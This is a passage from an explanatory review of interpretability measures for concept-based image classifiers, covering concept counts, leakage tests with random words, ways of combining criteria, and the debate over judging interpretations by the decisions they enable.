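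Suppose five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 to one of the bank's decisions, a total of 10. The first four add up to 9.6, so it takes four to account for 95 per cent of the total, but the first two are enough for 80 per cent. The number of concepts therefore means little unless the researcher also states the share they must account for, which De Santis and colleagues set at 95 per cent.

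An earlier measure counted the nonzero weights for each answer. With three answers and an average of five weights each, a model could use at most 15 concepts in total. That is too restrictive when one answer covers very different pictures, such as pineapples growing in a field and peeled pineapples. The NCC lets a model use many concepts overall, as long as it needs only a few for each picture.

De Santis and colleagues used it to test their own method, which combines the two ways of obtaining concepts. A sparse autoencoder finds features in an existing image network, and GPT-4.1 names each one from ten pictures that activate it and ten that do not. Because a name is only a hypothesis about the feature, the method trains a new layer to predict the named concept instead of using the feature directly. GPT-4.1 provides the training labels for this layer by labelling about 1,000 pictures for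 each name. A linear classifier then works from the layer's predictions.

This model classified 73.7 per cent of bird pictures correctly with an average of five contributing concepts, compared with 76.7 per cent for the original network. On ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, the figures were 72.2 and 76.2 per cent. Explanations could therefore be fairly short without much loss of accuracy.

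The researchers repeated the bird test with random words in place of the concept names. The real concepts gave higher accuracy when the structure was tight, at an NCC between three and five, but the random words did about equally well at an NCC of ten or more.

A tight structure did not always prevent random words from predicting well. In another method, a language model first assigned concepts to particular species, and an automatic detector then looked for each concept only in pictures of those species. With this method, random words reached nearly the accuracy of an ordinary network at an NCC of about 1.5. If the label "Tuesday" appears only on pictures of crows, learning to predict "Tuesday" is almost the same as learning to recognise crows. When the detector looked for every concept in every picture, accuracy fell sharply and the advantage of using more concepts returned. De Santis and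 colleagues acknowledge that a low NCC does not eliminate leakage, since random words still do much better than guessing.

### What one criterion can buy from the other

These proposals differ in how far they let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another.

| Way of combining criteria | Examples | What a gain in one criterion can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirements | Symmetries built into a network; a limit of five contributing concepts | Nothing, if another requirement fails |
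| Weighted sum | Structural cost plus matching cost; penalties during training | A loss in the other, at a constant rate |
| Harmonic mean | Clarity | A loss in the other, at a price that rises as the other gets worse |

Suppose the bank scores three interpretations from 0 to 1 on meaning and on structure, and requires a fixed minimum of 0.5 on each.

| Meaning | Structure | Fixed requirement | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
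|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Passes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | Fails | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | Fails | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The second interpretation ranks above the first under the ordinary average because its very familiar terms make up for its poor structure, but it ranks last under the harmonic mean. The third ranks highest under both averages, yet a fixed requirement rejects it because it falls short by 0.01.

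Panousis and Marcos say that strength in one part of Clarity cannot make up for weakness in another, but the formula does allow some compensation. In the first of the two invented models, a fall in precision from 0.60 to 0.59 is offset if accuracy rises from 0.80 to about 0.82. In the second, when precision falls from 0.20 to 0.19, even perfect accuracy cannot make up for it. Their own results contain a real trade. A standard concept bottleneck model was 61.7 per cent accurate with a precision of 0.65, while the highest-scoring model was 77.5 per cent accurate with a precision of 0.54. By the formula their scores are 0.71 and 0.72, so higher accuracy paid for less truthful concepts. (The paper prints 0.63 for the standard model, which does not match the other figures it gives.)

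Fixed requirements suit limits that the reader cannot exceed. If a loan officer can combine only four unfamiliar parts in memory, a fifth will be unmanageable even if other parts have better labels. A sum suits quantities that trade off in practice, such as the time it takes to learn a new term and the time it saves later. It can also represent an absolute limit by assigning an infinite matching penalty to a concept that the reader could never learn. An average is convenient for ranking many models, but the individual scores should appear beside it because the average does not show which criterion a model failed.

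### Judging interpretations by the decisions they enable

All these measures score interpretations on meaning and structure. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should also judge interpretations by what people can do with them. An interpretation is actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. It is more actionable if it specifies the action precisely and someone has shown that the action works.

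Orgad and colleagues think the field has too few tests of this kind. Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, although on a benchmark called AxBench, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than these methods did. For explanations given to users, Orgad and colleagues want experiments on whether people make better or faster decisions, understand what they read, and get consistent explanations for similar cases.

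Under this standard, the bank's explanations can rank differently for different people. The short rule in symbols is enough for a clerk who only has to predict the classifier's answers, but not for an officer handling a complaint. A developer might prefer a longer account that shows which weights to change.

An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted words and punctuation. For people who modify models, Orgad and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring that a change to the identified parts have the predicted effect and leave the model's other abilities intact. The risk remains for users whose only evidence is that their decisions improved.

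Research can also take years to prove useful. Orgad and colleagues discuss David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. They agree that exploratory work has value and do not require every study to have an immediate application.

Barbiero and colleagues share the aim but object that actionability gives no guidance on how to design a model. Suppose the bank finds that officers make no better decisions with an explanation than without one. The bank cannot tell from that result whether to shorten the explanation, rename its parts or make it more faithful. The symmetries at least suggest specific changes.

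The objection is fair, but decisions still need to be tested. Barbiero and colleagues hold that once the premises about a user are fixed, analysis and measurement can establish whether a model meets them, with no need to study people. They leave the choice of premises to user studies. If a model meets every requirement and officers still cannot spot its mistakes, the bank has good reason to doubt its assumptions about them.
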